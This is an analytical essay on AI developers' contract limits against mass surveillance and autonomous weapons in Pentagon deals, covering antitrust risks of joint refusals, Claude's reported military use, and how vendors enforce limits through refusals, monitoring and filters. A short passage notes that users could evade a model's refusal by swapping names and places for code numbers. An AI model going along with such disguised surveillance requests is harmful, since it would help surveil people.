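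Microsoft argued that its position was consistent with the law and with American public opinion, and that the government acknowledged this. If so, writing the limits into contracts would take no power from an elected government, but the companies would also have no need to refuse jointly. The objection that companies are overriding an elected government matters when the two disagree, and even Altman did not promise to always defer to the government. He said he would also be terrified if it decided that mass domestic surveillance was acceptable, but he did not say what OpenAI would then do.

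The best reply is to make the limits temporary and let Congress decide. Under Turner's framework, a company can retire a standard once Congress passes binding rules on the same subject, but only if the review body and the chief scientist agree that the new law is at least as protective. So if Congress openly voted to allow some kind of profiling that the framework forbids, the company would still refuse it.

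A stricter version would end the limit after any clear vote by Congress, whichever way it went. The companies would then be delaying a use until elected representatives had considered it, which is much easier to defend than a permanent ban. But they would have to stop refusing jointly even if Congress authorized the surveillance they had set out to prevent. Each company could still decline to sell on its own, as Anthropic did.

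## When antitrust law forbids a joint refusal

Anthropic did not break antitrust law by refusing the Pentagon's terms. A company acting alone may usually decide whom to sell to and on what conditions, as the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Colgate* (1919). But if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed to refuse together, the agreement would probably have been illegal. No court has ruled on an agreement quite like that, so this is a prediction based on the closest precedents, most of which are about money.

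### How a Section 1 case proceeds

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. A court first asks whether the companies agreed, then which test applies to the agreement, and then whether any of their justifications count.

A court can infer an unwritten agreement from the companies' conduct, but similar behavior alone is not enough. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a suit against regional telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories, because each could have had its own reasons. Two AI developers have not conspired if each refuses the same clause because of its own objections, even if each is watching the other.

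If there was an agreement, the court chooses between two tests. Agreements among competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are usually illegal per se, so the court condemns them without weighing benefits against harms. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing their effects on competition.

Joint refusals to deal, which lawyers call group boycotts, can fall under either test. In the mid-1980s, the Supreme Court limited the per se rule for boycotts mostly to cases where powerful firms try to cut off a competitor. AI developers jointly refusing the Pentagon's terms would not be doing that, but they would be agreeing not to supply their models for certain uses, which a court could call a limit on output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule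 to unfamiliar kinds of arrangements. Which test the developers would face is therefore uncertain.

### The trial lawyers' boycott

The closest precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn* (1990). In the early 1980s, Washington, D.C., paid private lawyers to represent criminal defendants who couldn't afford one, and about 100 lawyers took most of these cases. They earned $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it, under a cap that dated from 1970. In August 1983 the mayor told them he sympathized but had no money for a raise. They then signed a petition saying they would take no new cases until they got one.

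On September 6, about 90% of the lawyers stopped. Within ten days, senior figures in the city's courts believed the system was close to collapse. The city raised the rate to $35 on September 20, and the lawyers went back to work the next day.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, brought a case against the lawyers' association. The FTC estimated that the boycott would cost the city an extra $4 million to $5 million a year, about as much as the city had paid all such lawyers in 1982. The Court assumed in the lawyers' favor that the old rates were unreasonably low and that the raise had improved their clients' defense, but held that neither point mattered. All nine justices agreed that the boycott restrained trade and that its political aim did not exempt it. Six also held that the boycott was illegal per se, so the FTC did not have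 to prove that the lawyers had market power.

A joint refusal by AI developers would resemble the lawyers' boycott in some ways and differ in others:

| | Trial lawyers, 1983 | AI developers refusing together |
|---|---|---|
| **Sellers** | About 100 lawyers competing for the same cases | A few companies competing for the same contracts |
| **Buyer** | The city, the only buyer of this service | The Pentagon, one large buyer among many |
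| **Demand** | Higher pay | Two limits on use, with no change in price |
| **Alternatives for the buyer** | Almost none | Any developer that stays out, and open-weight models |
| **Gain to the sellers** | More income | Protection from losing the contract to a rival with looser terms |
| **Public benefit claimed** | Better defense for poor people | Privacy, and fewer mistaken killings |

The developers' best argument is that they would not be asking for money. The Court stressed that the lawyers' immediate objective was to raise their own pay, and called their boycott a "naked restraint" on price and output. But in the sellers' game, two developers earn 5 each from the contract whether they both hold or both accept, and the extra 4 from holding together is the value they place on the limits.

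The same game shows a weakness in that argument. A developer that keeps its limits when its rival does not loses the whole contract, so an agreement with its rival protects its revenue even if the price never changes. The Court also quoted the lower court's statement that the government's reason for wanting a service is irrelevant to whether suppliers restrained trade by refusing it "except upon their own terms". That wording is awkward for the developers because terms can include much more than price.

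The Pentagon's alternatives matter only under the rule of reason. If Grok could do nearly everything Claude did, the developers could argue that their joint refusal barely harmed the Pentagon. But the refusal would then do little to protect the limits, and one that protected them better would be harder to defend.

The lawyers also said they were defending their clients' constitutional right to counsel. Developers could similarly argue that their limits on surveillance defend the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. The Court rejected the lawyers' argument in a footnote that the Pentagon could cite against developers. It said an exemption for sincere constitutional concerns would let government contractors in nearly every field evade antitrust law "on the basis of their own theory of the government's obligations".

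### Safety as a defense

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society defended an ethics rule that banned competitive bidding by arguing that engineers who competed on price would do worse work and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, in safety as well as price, and the engineers could not ask a court to decide otherwise.

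Felstead infers that courts are unlikely to accept that competition itself is too dangerous for a particular industry. He allows that a judge might treat AI more charitably, because its possible harms are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not party to any sale. But he was writing about pausing AI development to avoid disaster. His argument is weaker for the two limits, because mass surveillance and mistaken strikes are grave harms but not disasters of that kind.

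The engineers argued that competition would make their own product worse. AI developers could try to distinguish that case by arguing that a customer might misuse a good product. But the Supreme Court has also rejected a similar argument. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), health insurers wanted dentists to send X-rays with their claims so that the insurers could check whether the treatment was necessary. A group of dentists jointly refused, arguing that insurers would misread the X-rays and deny patients the care they needed.

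The dentists' demand had nothing to do with price, and the Court declined to apply the per se rule. But it still ruled against them, without requiring a detailed study of the market. The customers wanted the X-rays, the dentists had agreed not to compete by supplying them, and the fear that customers would make bad choices did not justify that agreement. This precedent may be more worrying for AI developers than the trial lawyers' case, because it suggests that a court could decline to apply the per se rule to their joint refusal and still find it illegal.

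Lower courts have been slightly more open to social justifications. In 1993 a federal appeals court held that a trial judge had not given proper weight to leading universities' argument that their agreement not to compete over financial aid let more poor students attend. But the students who benefited were the universities' own customers. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), about limits on what colleges could give athletes, the Supreme Court repeated that serving important social goals does not excuse a restraint on competition.

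The developers would therefore need to show that their joint refusal benefits competition. They could argue, for example, that people buy more AI services when they trust that the same models are not being used to watch them. That is possible, but nobody has measured it, and each company could earn that trust by keeping the limits independently.

### Political boycotts

The First Amendment protects some boycotts. In the 1960s, Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, stopped buying from white merchants to demand equal treatment. The merchants sued for their losses, and in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protected the nonviolent parts of the boycott.

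The trial lawyers relied on *Claiborne* and lost. The Court said the Mississippi boycotters were customers who wanted no special advantage for themselves, while the lawyers were competitors seeking more pay. AI developers would fall between the two, because they would be competitors but might be acting against their financial interest, as Anthropic did. The Court has said that *Claiborne* does not cover competitors who "stand to profit financially from a lessening of competition", and the Pentagon would argue that this describes developers who no longer had to fear being undercut.

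Customers and employees have much more freedom to act together than competing companies do. People who urged one another to leave ChatGPT in March were organizing a boycott, as the residents of Claiborne County did. Employees who sign an open letter asking two companies to refuse are expressing an opinion, and their signatures don't commit either employer. Executives who receive the letter, however, need a lawyer's advice before they discuss it with a competitor.

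### Five ways to hold the same limits

**Separate public pledges** carry the least antitrust risk. If each developer announces that it will not sell without the limits, and intends to keep to that whatever its rivals do, there is no agreement to challenge. Felstead reaches the same view about AI companies that voluntarily pause development under public pressure.

Companies can still end up in court over public statements. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI business publicly expressed support the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed a proposed class action. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege this exchange was an illegal agreement to give customers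 less for their money. Under *Twombly*, they need facts that point to a deal rather than to four executives with similar opinions. The speed of the replies is one fact they can cite.

The wording of a pledge also affects its antitrust risk. In 2004 the chief executive of Valassis, which printed newspaper coupon inserts, used a call with investors to describe how the company would end a price war with its main rival. The FTC treated the call as an unlawful invitation to collude, without alleging that the rival had accepted, and Valassis settled. "We will refuse" is therefore much safer than "we will refuse if Google does". Anthropic's refusal in February was unconditional, but its later offer to pause development if other developers verifiably did the same was closer to the second wording.

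**Joint lobbying for a law** is nearly as safe, and may be safer if the companies do nothing else together. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after Supreme Court cases from 1961 and 1965, competitors may jointly ask the government for action that would restrain trade. In the 1961 case, railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt truckers. AI developers could lobby together for a ban on searching purchased data about Americans, even if the ban hurt a rival.

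AI developers could not jointly refuse to sell while waiting for Congress to vote. The U.S. Supreme Court drew this line in the trial lawyers' case, when it distinguished the lawyers, who restrained trade to get a law passed, from the railroads, which had sought a law that would restrain trade. This is a serious problem for a joint refusal that lasts only until Congress votes. Making the refusal temporary answers much of the democratic objection, but it also makes the refusal look more like what the trial lawyers did.

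The doctrine is less certain to protect lobbying of the Pentagon itself. Some lower courts have held that it does not cover companies dealing with the government as a customer, and others disagree. Developers who jointly asked the Pentagon to put the same limits in every contract would be both asking for a policy and negotiating a sale. If the Pentagon decided on uniform limits itself, the developers would face little antitrust risk, because each would be accepting the buyer's terms.

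**An open standard that each firm may ignore** carries moderate risk. The main case is *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988). A private fire-safety association wrote an electrical code that many governments adopted as law. When the association considered approving plastic pipe for electrical wiring, makers of steel pipe packed its annual meeting with 230 new members, who voted the proposal down. The Supreme Court held that the Noerr-Pennington doctrine did not protect the steel pipe makers, even though the code often became law.

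The Court also observed that agreeing on a product standard amounts to agreeing not to make or sell certain products. Courts tolerate these agreements because standards can benefit buyers and fair procedures can stop companies from using standards against rivals. An independent body would face fairly little antitrust risk if it wrote definitions of "mass surveillance" and "human control", heard from the Pentagon as well as the developers, and left each company free to adopt the definitions. The risk would rise if members promised to follow the standard or punished those who didn't. A court might also consider a rule about what customers may do less like an ordinary technical standard than a rule about how to test a model.

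**Separate contracts with one auditor** are riskier. Felstead analyzes a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which each developer hires the same outside auditor to test its models for dangerous abilities. If one developer's model fails, the others must also pause work on similar models. Felstead thinks objective tests and an independent auditor would give the developers a plausible argument for the rule of reason. But one developer's failed test would reduce another's output, much as a direct agreement would.

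Courts have treated separate agreements as a joint boycott before. In the 1990s, Toys "R" Us persuaded leading toy makers one by one to withhold popular toys from discount warehouse clubs. Each agreed on the understanding that its competitors would too, and in 2000 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the toy makers had joined a boycott. An auditor that only checked whether each AI developer was keeping its own promise would carry much less antitrust risk than one whose report released all the developers from their promises when one broke its own.

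**A mutual promise not to sell without the limits** is the riskiest of the five. Felstead sees considerable risk of per se condemnation in a contract among developers to pause their work. His conclusion covers only pauses, but a contract not to supply the Pentagon on the Pentagon's terms would carry at least as much risk. Nobody has tested either kind of contract in court. The developers could argue that they would still sell to the Pentagon for every other use, but the dentists' refusal was also partial, since they withheld only the X-rays and kept treating patients and filing claims.

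### Why a credible promise is also evidence

In the sellers' game, a developer that can break its pledge without penalty will accept the buyer's terms however much it trusts its rival. Suppose the two sign a contract under which a defector pays a fine worth 3, and the penalty for refusing alone is also 3. Each will then keep its pledge as long as it thinks the other is at least 71% likely to do the same. A fine worth 6 lowers that threshold to about 29%.

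The fine that makes the promise believable is also a clause in a contract between competitors. The agreement's other useful features also give a plaintiff evidence that would otherwise have to be inferred from the companies' behavior. A signed text records the terms, notices to rivals show that the companies were communicating, and inspections show that each company's refusal depended on the others'. Felstead calls this the real quagmire in his analysis of a pause.

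The law therefore allows the weakest promises most readily. A developer could partly overcome this problem on its own, for example by publishing its contract clause and promising to compensate its commercial customers if it ever dropped the clause. Rivals could then trust the pledge more, although none of them would be a party to it. If the developers planned matching promises together, they would again be making an agreement.

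Publishing identical clauses on the same day would also look planned. Clauses that each company wrote separately are easier to defend but harder to compare, and comparing them was already a problem in February.

### Who could sue

The trial lawyers were only ordered not to organize another boycott, but AI developers could also owe heavy damages. A private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case recovers three times its losses, and since 1990 the federal government has been able to do the same when it is the injured buyer. If a joint refusal cost the Pentagon $100 million in delays and replacements, the damages would be $300 million. The government could collect the full amount from one company, which would have no right under federal antitrust law to make the others pay their share.

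The Justice Department can also bring criminal charges, though it normally reserves them for clear cases of price fixing, bid rigging or market division. State attorneys general can sue under federal or state law. As Felstead points out, a federal decision to leave a company alone does not bind them, so even a friendly administration could not guarantee that the company won't be sued.

The present administration disfavors joint commitments that have a political element. In June 2025 the FTC allowed the advertising companies Omnicom and Interpublic to merge on condition that the merged company not coordinate with others to keep advertising away from publishers because of their politics. A year earlier, X had sued a federation of advertisers over an alleged boycott of its platform. The lawsuit led the federation to close the group that set its standards for avoiding harmful content within days,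 long before any court could rule on the case. The federation said the allegations had drained the group's resources.

Antitrust enforcers have also challenged climate commitments. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued the investment firms BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, accusing them of using shared climate goals to make coal companies produce less. The Justice Department and the FTC filed a brief supporting the states' legal theory, and in August 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. The FTC also investigated four heavy-truck makers over an agreement on cleaner engines, even though the agreement was with California. It closed that investigation in August 2025, after the companies disavowed the agreement.

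These actions don't establish that the agreements were illegal, since one ended in a merger condition, another in a voluntary promise, and the Texas ruling only allowed the case to continue. But they show that officials are willing to treat a shared principle as a restraint of trade. Developers who jointly refused a Pentagon demand would be a more obvious target than the parties to these agreements, and the government would be both the customer they had refused and the one deciding whether to sue.

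### Getting permission first

Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed agreement. Singh recommends requesting one in an article on Anthropic's consortium for finding software flaws with its Mythos model, and notes that the department used such letters during the COVID-19 pandemic to clear joint efforts to supply protective equipment and medicine. A favorable letter makes a federal case much less likely but still possible, and it doesn't prevent states or private plaintiffs from suing. To get a letter for a joint refusal, developers would have to submit their plan to the department that was defending the Pentagon in court against Anthropic.

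General guidance would be less awkward to obtain. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on agreements among competitors. Cadwalader's *In a Once-in-a-Generation Opportunity, the FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment* reports that the agencies said the guidelines no longer reflected later court decisions or advances in economics and computing. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

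In February 2026, the agencies opened a joint inquiry into replacing the guidelines. The FTC asked for comments by April 24 on topics such as information sharing and "conditional dealing with competitors". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the agencies as still revising the guidelines in July, and antitrust experts were still asking for guidance on AI safety in mid-November. The inquiry seems to have produced nothing yet that a developer could rely on.

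Even new guidelines might not protect a joint refusal. One of the more generous proposals comes from Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC. In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (2026), he asks for safe harbors (categories of conduct that the agencies would ordinarily not challenge) covering joint research, safety testing and technical standards for AI. He argues that vague rules deter companies from useful projects. But he would exclude "naked agreements" on price, output or customer allocation, and a court could easily treat a joint refusal as one of these.

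Congress drew a similar line in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. Under the act, courts must judge joint research by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in advance risk paying only actual damages rather than triple damages. The act does not cover agreements that restrict how a participant markets, distributes or provides a product. Anthropic and Google could jointly test how often their models misidentify targets under the act, but it would not protect an agreement that neither would sell a model for autonomous weapons. Each company could use the test results to decide for itself whether to sell one. The act also protects organizations that write standards, but that protection may not extend to the companies that take part.

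Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests amending the act to allow limits on output that reduce a demonstrable risk, under a process that is transparent, temporary and open to review. He also uses as a model the 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability. The amendment might cover a joint refusal if Congress defined the risk broadly enough. A law modeled on the 2015 one would let developers warn one another about how a model fails, but not agree on how to respond.

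Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers the most complete protection. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defense, and companies that follow such an agreement have a defense against antitrust claims. Officials supervise the meetings, and the attorney general must find that no less restrictive arrangement would work. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. Hegseth had threatened to use a different part of the same law to compel Anthropic to supply Claude. A president who wanted common limits on military AI could use section 708 to write them with the developers. Developers could not use it to set limits the president opposed, because the government has to sponsor the agreement.

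### Whether the fear is exaggerated

Some lawyers and executives think antitrust law leaves plenty of room for cooperation on safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies already have several routes with different degrees of protection. When Amodei asked the government in September for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Felstead, who wants the law clarified, also thinks most joint safety work would probably survive a challenge, but he worries that cautious company lawyers will block it anyway.

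Most of the antitrust experts on a panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought existing law was adequate. Nearly all opposed a special exemption for companies that agree to slow down AI, though many wanted guidance or quick business review letters. One expert doubted, because of the engineers' case, that the agencies may weigh safety against lost competition at all. If that expert is right, even official guidance could not make safety a reliable defense in court.

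Critics of the companies go further and see the requests as a way to get permission to collude. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes Ferguson as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an exemption together. He argued that the regulation keeps out new competitors and the exemption lets the existing ones cooperate. One of the Chamber's experts argued that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that hurt competition. The steel-pipe makers in *Allied Tube* are a good example.

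Both views are mostly about testing models or slowing their development. The optimists are probably right that joint research, shared definitions and lobbying carry little risk if the companies are careful, but their argument doesn't cover a mutual promise to refuse a customer's terms. The critics' case is strongest against a broad exemption that would let the leading companies agree on how fast to release products, since less competition would save them enormous sums. A narrow exemption for the two limits would give them much less to gain, but it would still let a few companies settle contract terms together, and once they were meeting regularly they might agree on other terms too.

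Either kind of exemption has poor prospects. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that some senators had tried to attach one to the annual defense legislation. But Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies, and in October the administration dismissed the industry's request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. An exemption for refusing the Pentagon would be even harder to pass. If Congress wanted to protect the two limits, it could write them into law instead, which would also bind a developer that had never agreed to refuse.

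## Whether the limits changed what the military did

Even a sincere, well-drafted limit changes what the military does only if the military would otherwise have used AI for the forbidden purpose, the limit would have stopped that use, and nothing else could have done the same job. Suppose, for illustration, that the first condition is 40% likely to hold over some period, the second is 50% likely given the first, and the third is 25% likely given both. The chance that the limit made a difference is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 5%.

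Nobody outside the government can reliably quantify these conditions, because most of the evidence is classified. The public evidence is still relevant to all three.

### What the military did with Claude

Both limits allowed everything the military has reportedly done with Claude. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cites two sources who said the military used Claude during the January raid in Venezuela, not just to prepare for it. Axios could not confirm what Claude did there. The military had previously used Claude to analyze satellite images and intelligence, which Anthropic's policy allowed.

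More is known about Claude's use in the war in Iran. The Washington Post's *Pentagon leverages AI in Iran strikes amid feud with Anthropic* reports that Maven, running with Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their precise coordinates, ranked them by importance and assessed the damage after each strike. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, citing the Guardian, adds that Palantir's system also recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike.

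It is harder to say how much of this Claude did. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on, because Maven could combine data and assess damage before language models existed. It cites Shashank Joshi of The Economist, who said Claude helps coordinate Maven's other models and does not recommend targets directly. That seems to conflict with what the Post's sources said, unless they were describing Maven as a whole.

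Claude also had little to do with the best-known measure of Maven's value. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match a targeting cell that had employed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war, but Maven only began using Claude in late 2024. However, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an anonymous official's estimate that language models made targeting another five times faster. Claude probably sped up the campaign, but the United States could have fought it without Claude.

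### The Minab school strike

On February 28, the first day of the war, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Amnesty International reported that it killed at least 120 children. Several investigations concluded that the missile was probably an American-made Tomahawk. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Amodei told Bloomberg in June that the strike was "a really terrible thing to happen". He said that he did not know what role Claude had played, but that such a use would not have broken Anthropic's policies. The principle was that "a human makes the final decision", and he thought the military had followed it.

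The Next Web rightly objects that Amodei could not know whether the military had obeyed the principle if he did not know how it had used the model. He had better grounds for what he said about the policy itself, which allowed Claude to propose targets as long as a person approved each strike.

The New York Times, as cited by Defense One, reported that the Pentagon's preliminary investigation found the building had once belonged to the military base next door. Someone fenced it off between 2013 and 2016, and the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. If so, the mistake was in an outdated record that nobody checked, and a person could have approved the strike in good faith.

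US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. That average overstates how rushed the targeting decisions were, since planners had probably reviewed many targets beforehand and several teams can work at once. But Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, warned in June that adding Claude to the system could dilute human judgment. "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" he asked.

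Anthropic's weapons limit required a person to decide but did not specify how much time or information that person needed. It therefore would not have stopped planners from using AI to produce targets faster than they could verify them, which is the most plausible way for AI to have contributed to this strike. Turner's proposed standard would at least have addressed this problem, because it rejects any system that works too fast for proper assessment.

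### What the Pentagon wanted, and what it has done since

On February 26, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that the Pentagon had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", according to AP. He added that such surveillance is illegal and that it did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. In April, President Trump told Time that a human would always make lethal decisions, Good Morning America reported.

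These statements seem to cover less than the two limits forbade, so the limits may still have blocked something the Pentagon planned to do. Parnell ruled out illegal surveillance, while Anthropic was mainly worried about searches of purchased data, which are probably legal. "Human involvement" is also a loose test for weapons. Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, a system counts as only semi-autonomous if it attacks "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, so one human decision can cover many targets.

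Experts also disagree about where autonomy begins. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that people focus too much on the drone and too little on the software that chooses its target and orders the strike. It would treat that software as a weapon in its own right. Under that definition, a future version of Maven that chose targets and ordered strikes without waiting for approval would be an autonomous weapon, even if the missiles it launched were ordinary.

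No public evidence shows that the US military has put a rival's model into a fully autonomous weapon since it replaced Claude. The Intercept mentions a New York Times report on fully autonomous drones in a passage about American strikes, but Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) shows that the drone in that report was Russian.

However, the Pentagon is preparing to use much more autonomy. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on September 30 Hegseth announced a command to bring together and improve the military's drone operations. Two months later, its organizers were still setting deadlines for establishing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon's existing autonomous warfare group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and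 the budget request for fiscal 2027 was roughly $54 billion, about 240 times as much. Much of that could go to drones that people still direct, but a department spending on this scale may want something different in two years from what Parnell said it wanted in February.

The rules are changing as well. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) notes that Hegseth's January memo apparently dropped a requirement for appropriate human judgment. The directive containing that requirement stayed in force, but on June 5 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Hegseth in a letter how he would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

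Domestic surveillance is much harder to see from outside than a new command or a drone strike. A search of purchased location records leaves no wreckage, and the people in the records never learn of it. Classification hides most of the other evidence too:

- what Claude did during the Venezuela raid, and whether it had any part in the Minab strike
- how often Claude refused a military request, and what the user did next
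- whether anyone has used ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok for something that Anthropic's limits would have forbidden.

Some members of Congress may know more, because the law requires the Pentagon to report to the defense committees every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. But if the Pentagon does not count Maven as a weapon, no similar report covers what a language model does inside it.

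### How a limit could stop a forbidden use

A contract clause works only if somebody notices a breach. In February, a source told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had always complied with its policy, but the company could not see the prompts. Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* describes the company's disputed inquiry to Palantir about the Venezuela raid. A senior official cited that inquiry as a reason to reconsider the whole partnership. A vendor has a strong reason to stay quiet if it can detect a breach only by asking and may lose the contract for asking.

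Someone also had to judge whether a use breached Anthropic's clauses. That depended on whether a search was "mass" surveillance and whether a person was really in the loop, not on whether the use was lawful. On a classified network, the military would make those judgments first. A court could review them only if Anthropic learned enough to sue, and by then the company's main remedy would be to stop supplying new models.

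Trained refusals don't require the vendor to see how its model is used, but the model can refuse only on the basis of the information it is given. A request to rank 50 vehicles by military importance may be identical whether an officer will check the list or software will send it straight to a missile. Refusals are therefore a poor way to enforce a rule about human approval. They might work better against surveillance, since a request to identify everyone at a protest in Ohio reveals its purpose, but a user could replace the names and places with code numbers. The customer can also press for fewer refusals, as the Pentagon did with OpenAI, or for adjustable filters, which Google agreed to.

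A vendor that monitors usage could catch misuse that a model judging one request at a time would miss. One search for an American's phone may look like counterintelligence, but 10,000 in a week look like mass surveillance. Monitoring is probably the best technical check on the surveillance limit, but it requires the vendor to see the traffic or at least run software that scans it. Even for OpenAI, which says it controls its own filters, it is not publicly known whether staff can review classified prompts.

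Monitoring that can block a request may now conflict with presidential policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to ensure that no company has the "capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that personnel depend on. The same sentence includes the phrase "without Federal Government knowledge and approval", which could apply to every prohibited action or only to the last one listed, modifying a system. If it applies to them all, OpenAI's filters are acceptable as long as the Pentagon has approved them. If it applies only to modifying a system, any filter that can block a request may violate the policy.

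The vendor's engineers may learn more about how the military uses a system than its software can detect. Under the contract that The Intercept obtained, an OpenAI engineer who helps an analyst build a tool will often learn what the tool is for. But a security clearance restricts what the engineer may tell colleagues who lack one, and the engineer's job is to make the system work for the customer. Engineers would be most useful as a check if the contract named a cleared person at the company to whom they could report a suspected breach of the limits.

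Withdrawing the service is the vendor's last resort. Anthropic could not withdraw the copies already on classified networks, and the June memorandum makes trying to do so riskier. It orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including subcontractors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that many see this rule as a response to the Anthropic dispute. Agency heads can waive the rule for up to a year when national security requires the company's product, so a vendor with a model that nobody else can match may still get an exception.

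### Closed networks and open-weight models

How much of this a vendor can do depends on who runs the model:

| | Vendor runs it in its own cloud | Government runs it on a closed network | Government runs an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seeing how people use it** | Possible, if the contract allows | Usually impossible | Impossible |
| **Trained refusals** | Vendor can change them at any time | Stay as delivered until the next version | Government can train them away |
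| **Filters** | Vendor can update them | Government controls them, or must approve changes | Government chooses whether to have any |
| **Withdrawal** | Immediate | Only by refusing to supply new versions | Impossible |

Claude Gov was in the middle column. OpenAI claims some of the powers in the first column on a classified cloud.

A developer that releases an open-weight model keeps none of these controls. The White House memorandum tells agencies to adapt "commercial or open-source AI technologies" and allows them to customize the models themselves. A company's restrictions on one product can achieve little when it also gives a model away. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* reports that Google released Gemma 4, a free model, under the Apache 2.0 license three weeks before the deal. That license does not restrict what users may do with the software. The Pentagon's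 contract for Gemini at least mentions surveillance and autonomous weapons, but anyone can run Gemma without agreeing to such terms. Gemma is less capable than Gemini, so the absence of terms matters most for uses that don't need the strongest model.

Autonomous weapons may be one of those uses. The Russian drone that killed three Ukrainians in July ran on an Nvidia minicomputer, which Nvidia doesn't sell in Russia but buyers can get from resellers. A drone that has to recognize a vehicle and steer into it needs a small, fast vision system far more than it needs Claude. The Pentagon could have bought such drones from specialists even if every leading developer had adopted Anthropic's weapons limit. The limit would matter more for software that plans a whole battle and assigns targets to hundreds of drones, because that software has to read reports, compare options and change plans. Language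 models are also well suited to combining records about millions of Americans, though an open-weight model may be good enough.

### Indirect effects

A limit that doesn't directly block a use can still affect what the government, other companies or Congress do. The clearest indirect effect of Anthropic's refusal worked against the company. Without the dispute, Trump would probably still have issued a memorandum on AI and national security, but it is hard to see why he would have ordered agencies to drop vendors that restrict their products. That order subjects every developer to a general version of the rule that Hegseth first applied to Anthropic.

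Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's decision to ban Claude also led to the months of migration. While the military waited for a replacement, the model doing most of its classified work still came from a company that had not agreed to the two uses. The limits would have disappeared at once if Anthropic had signed in February, but its refusal kept them in place, at least on paper, for another two to seven months.

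OpenAI very probably would not have made its March amendment on surveillance without Anthropic's refusal. Critics noticed the gap over purchased data within days because they were comparing the two companies. xAI, which signed before the dispute came to a head, is not known to have obtained a similar amendment. Google's contract names the same two uses as Anthropic's limits, which suggests that the dispute influenced its wording, but Google might have used such language anyway because the Pentagon's own policy refers to human judgment. The public cannot tell whether OpenAI's amended wording has stopped any searches, because that information is classified.

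Google told the government on February 11 that it was leaving the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest. That was 13 days before Hegseth's ultimatum and 15 days before Amodei's public refusal, so the refusal did not cause Google's exit. The press had reported in January on Anthropic's disagreement with the Pentagon, so Google's ethics reviewers could have had it in mind, but no public evidence suggests that they did.

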